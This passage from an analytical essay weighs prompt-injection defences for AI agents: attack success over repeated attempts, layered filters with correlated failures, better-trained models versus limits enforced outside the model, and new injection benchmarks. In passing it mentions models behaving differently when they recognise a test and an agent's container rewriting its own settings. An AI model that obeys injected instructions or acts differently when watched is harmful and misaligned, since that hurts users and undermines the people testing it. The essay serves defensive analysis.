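Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the next, which is seldom true of attacks on a model. The results for Opus 4.6 show how large an error the assumption of independence can cause. A single attempt on the agent that operated a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker's overall success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the overall rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt and reached practically 100% long before the 200th. Some tasks were probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts on the hard ones mostly failed.

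Suppose a defence blocks every attack on 99 mailboxes and none on the hundredth, so that it also stops 99% of attempts on average. An attacker who picks one mailbox at random and attacks it 100 times, like someone with a grudge against Hannah, has only a 1% chance of getting in. An attacker who sends one email to each mailbox, like a criminal who doesn't care whose mail it is, is certain to succeed once. The simple calculation overstates how well the defence works against this second attacker.

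Attempts can also depend on each other, because the attacker may learn from a failed attempt what to change. The tenth try can then be better than the first, as it was for the attacker that trained against Meta-SecAlign. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

If a trained model obeys 5% of injections and a filter misses 10%, the two defences together let through 0.5%, provided that their failures are unrelated. But an unfamiliar kind of injection might get past both. If the filter missed every injection that the model obeyed, the combination would still let through 5%.

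### Better models or outside limits

Some people expect training to reduce injections to a minor nuisance. Their best evidence is recent progress. Fable 5's rate in the coding test was a fifth of Opus 4.8's, and Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan. They can also argue that limits set outside the model are too crude to enforce rules that require judgement, and that a good enough model could apply these rules much as a human assistant would. Companies already let human assistants handle email, even though they sometimes fall for fraudulent messages.

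Those who want limits outside the model reply that a low average rate of successful attacks offers little reassurance when an attacker can choose which attack to use. They can cite David C's warning that models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The comparison with a human assistant is also weaker than it looks, because a message that fools a popular model may work on every agent built on it, while one that fools a human assistant may not fool another.

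New tests can expose failures that older ones missed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. The company says its attacks succeed against frontier models more often than those in any other test, and that it knows of no other test with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. As an AI security company, PromptArmor has an interest in alarming results, but one confirmed success is enough to show that a model can resist every attack in other tests and still be vulnerable. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, which makes good test results harder to trust.

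Limits enforced outside the model have also failed. AutoGen Studio's login check didn't work, and Auto-GPT's container could rewrite its own settings. Developers could find those faults in the code and repair them, but nobody can yet identify which part of a model will cause it to follow future injected instructions.

The two sides could agree more in practice than they do on principle, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failure would do. If an injection makes Hannah's agent book a useless sales call, she can delete it, and a model that resists 99.9% of attempts is probably good enough. She can't take back the lawyer's message, so in that case a mail account without permission to send to strangers is worth the inconvenience, however good the model becomes. Better models strengthen the case for loosening limits on reversible actions, where the restrictions get in users' way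 every day and the attacks they prevent are becoming rarer.
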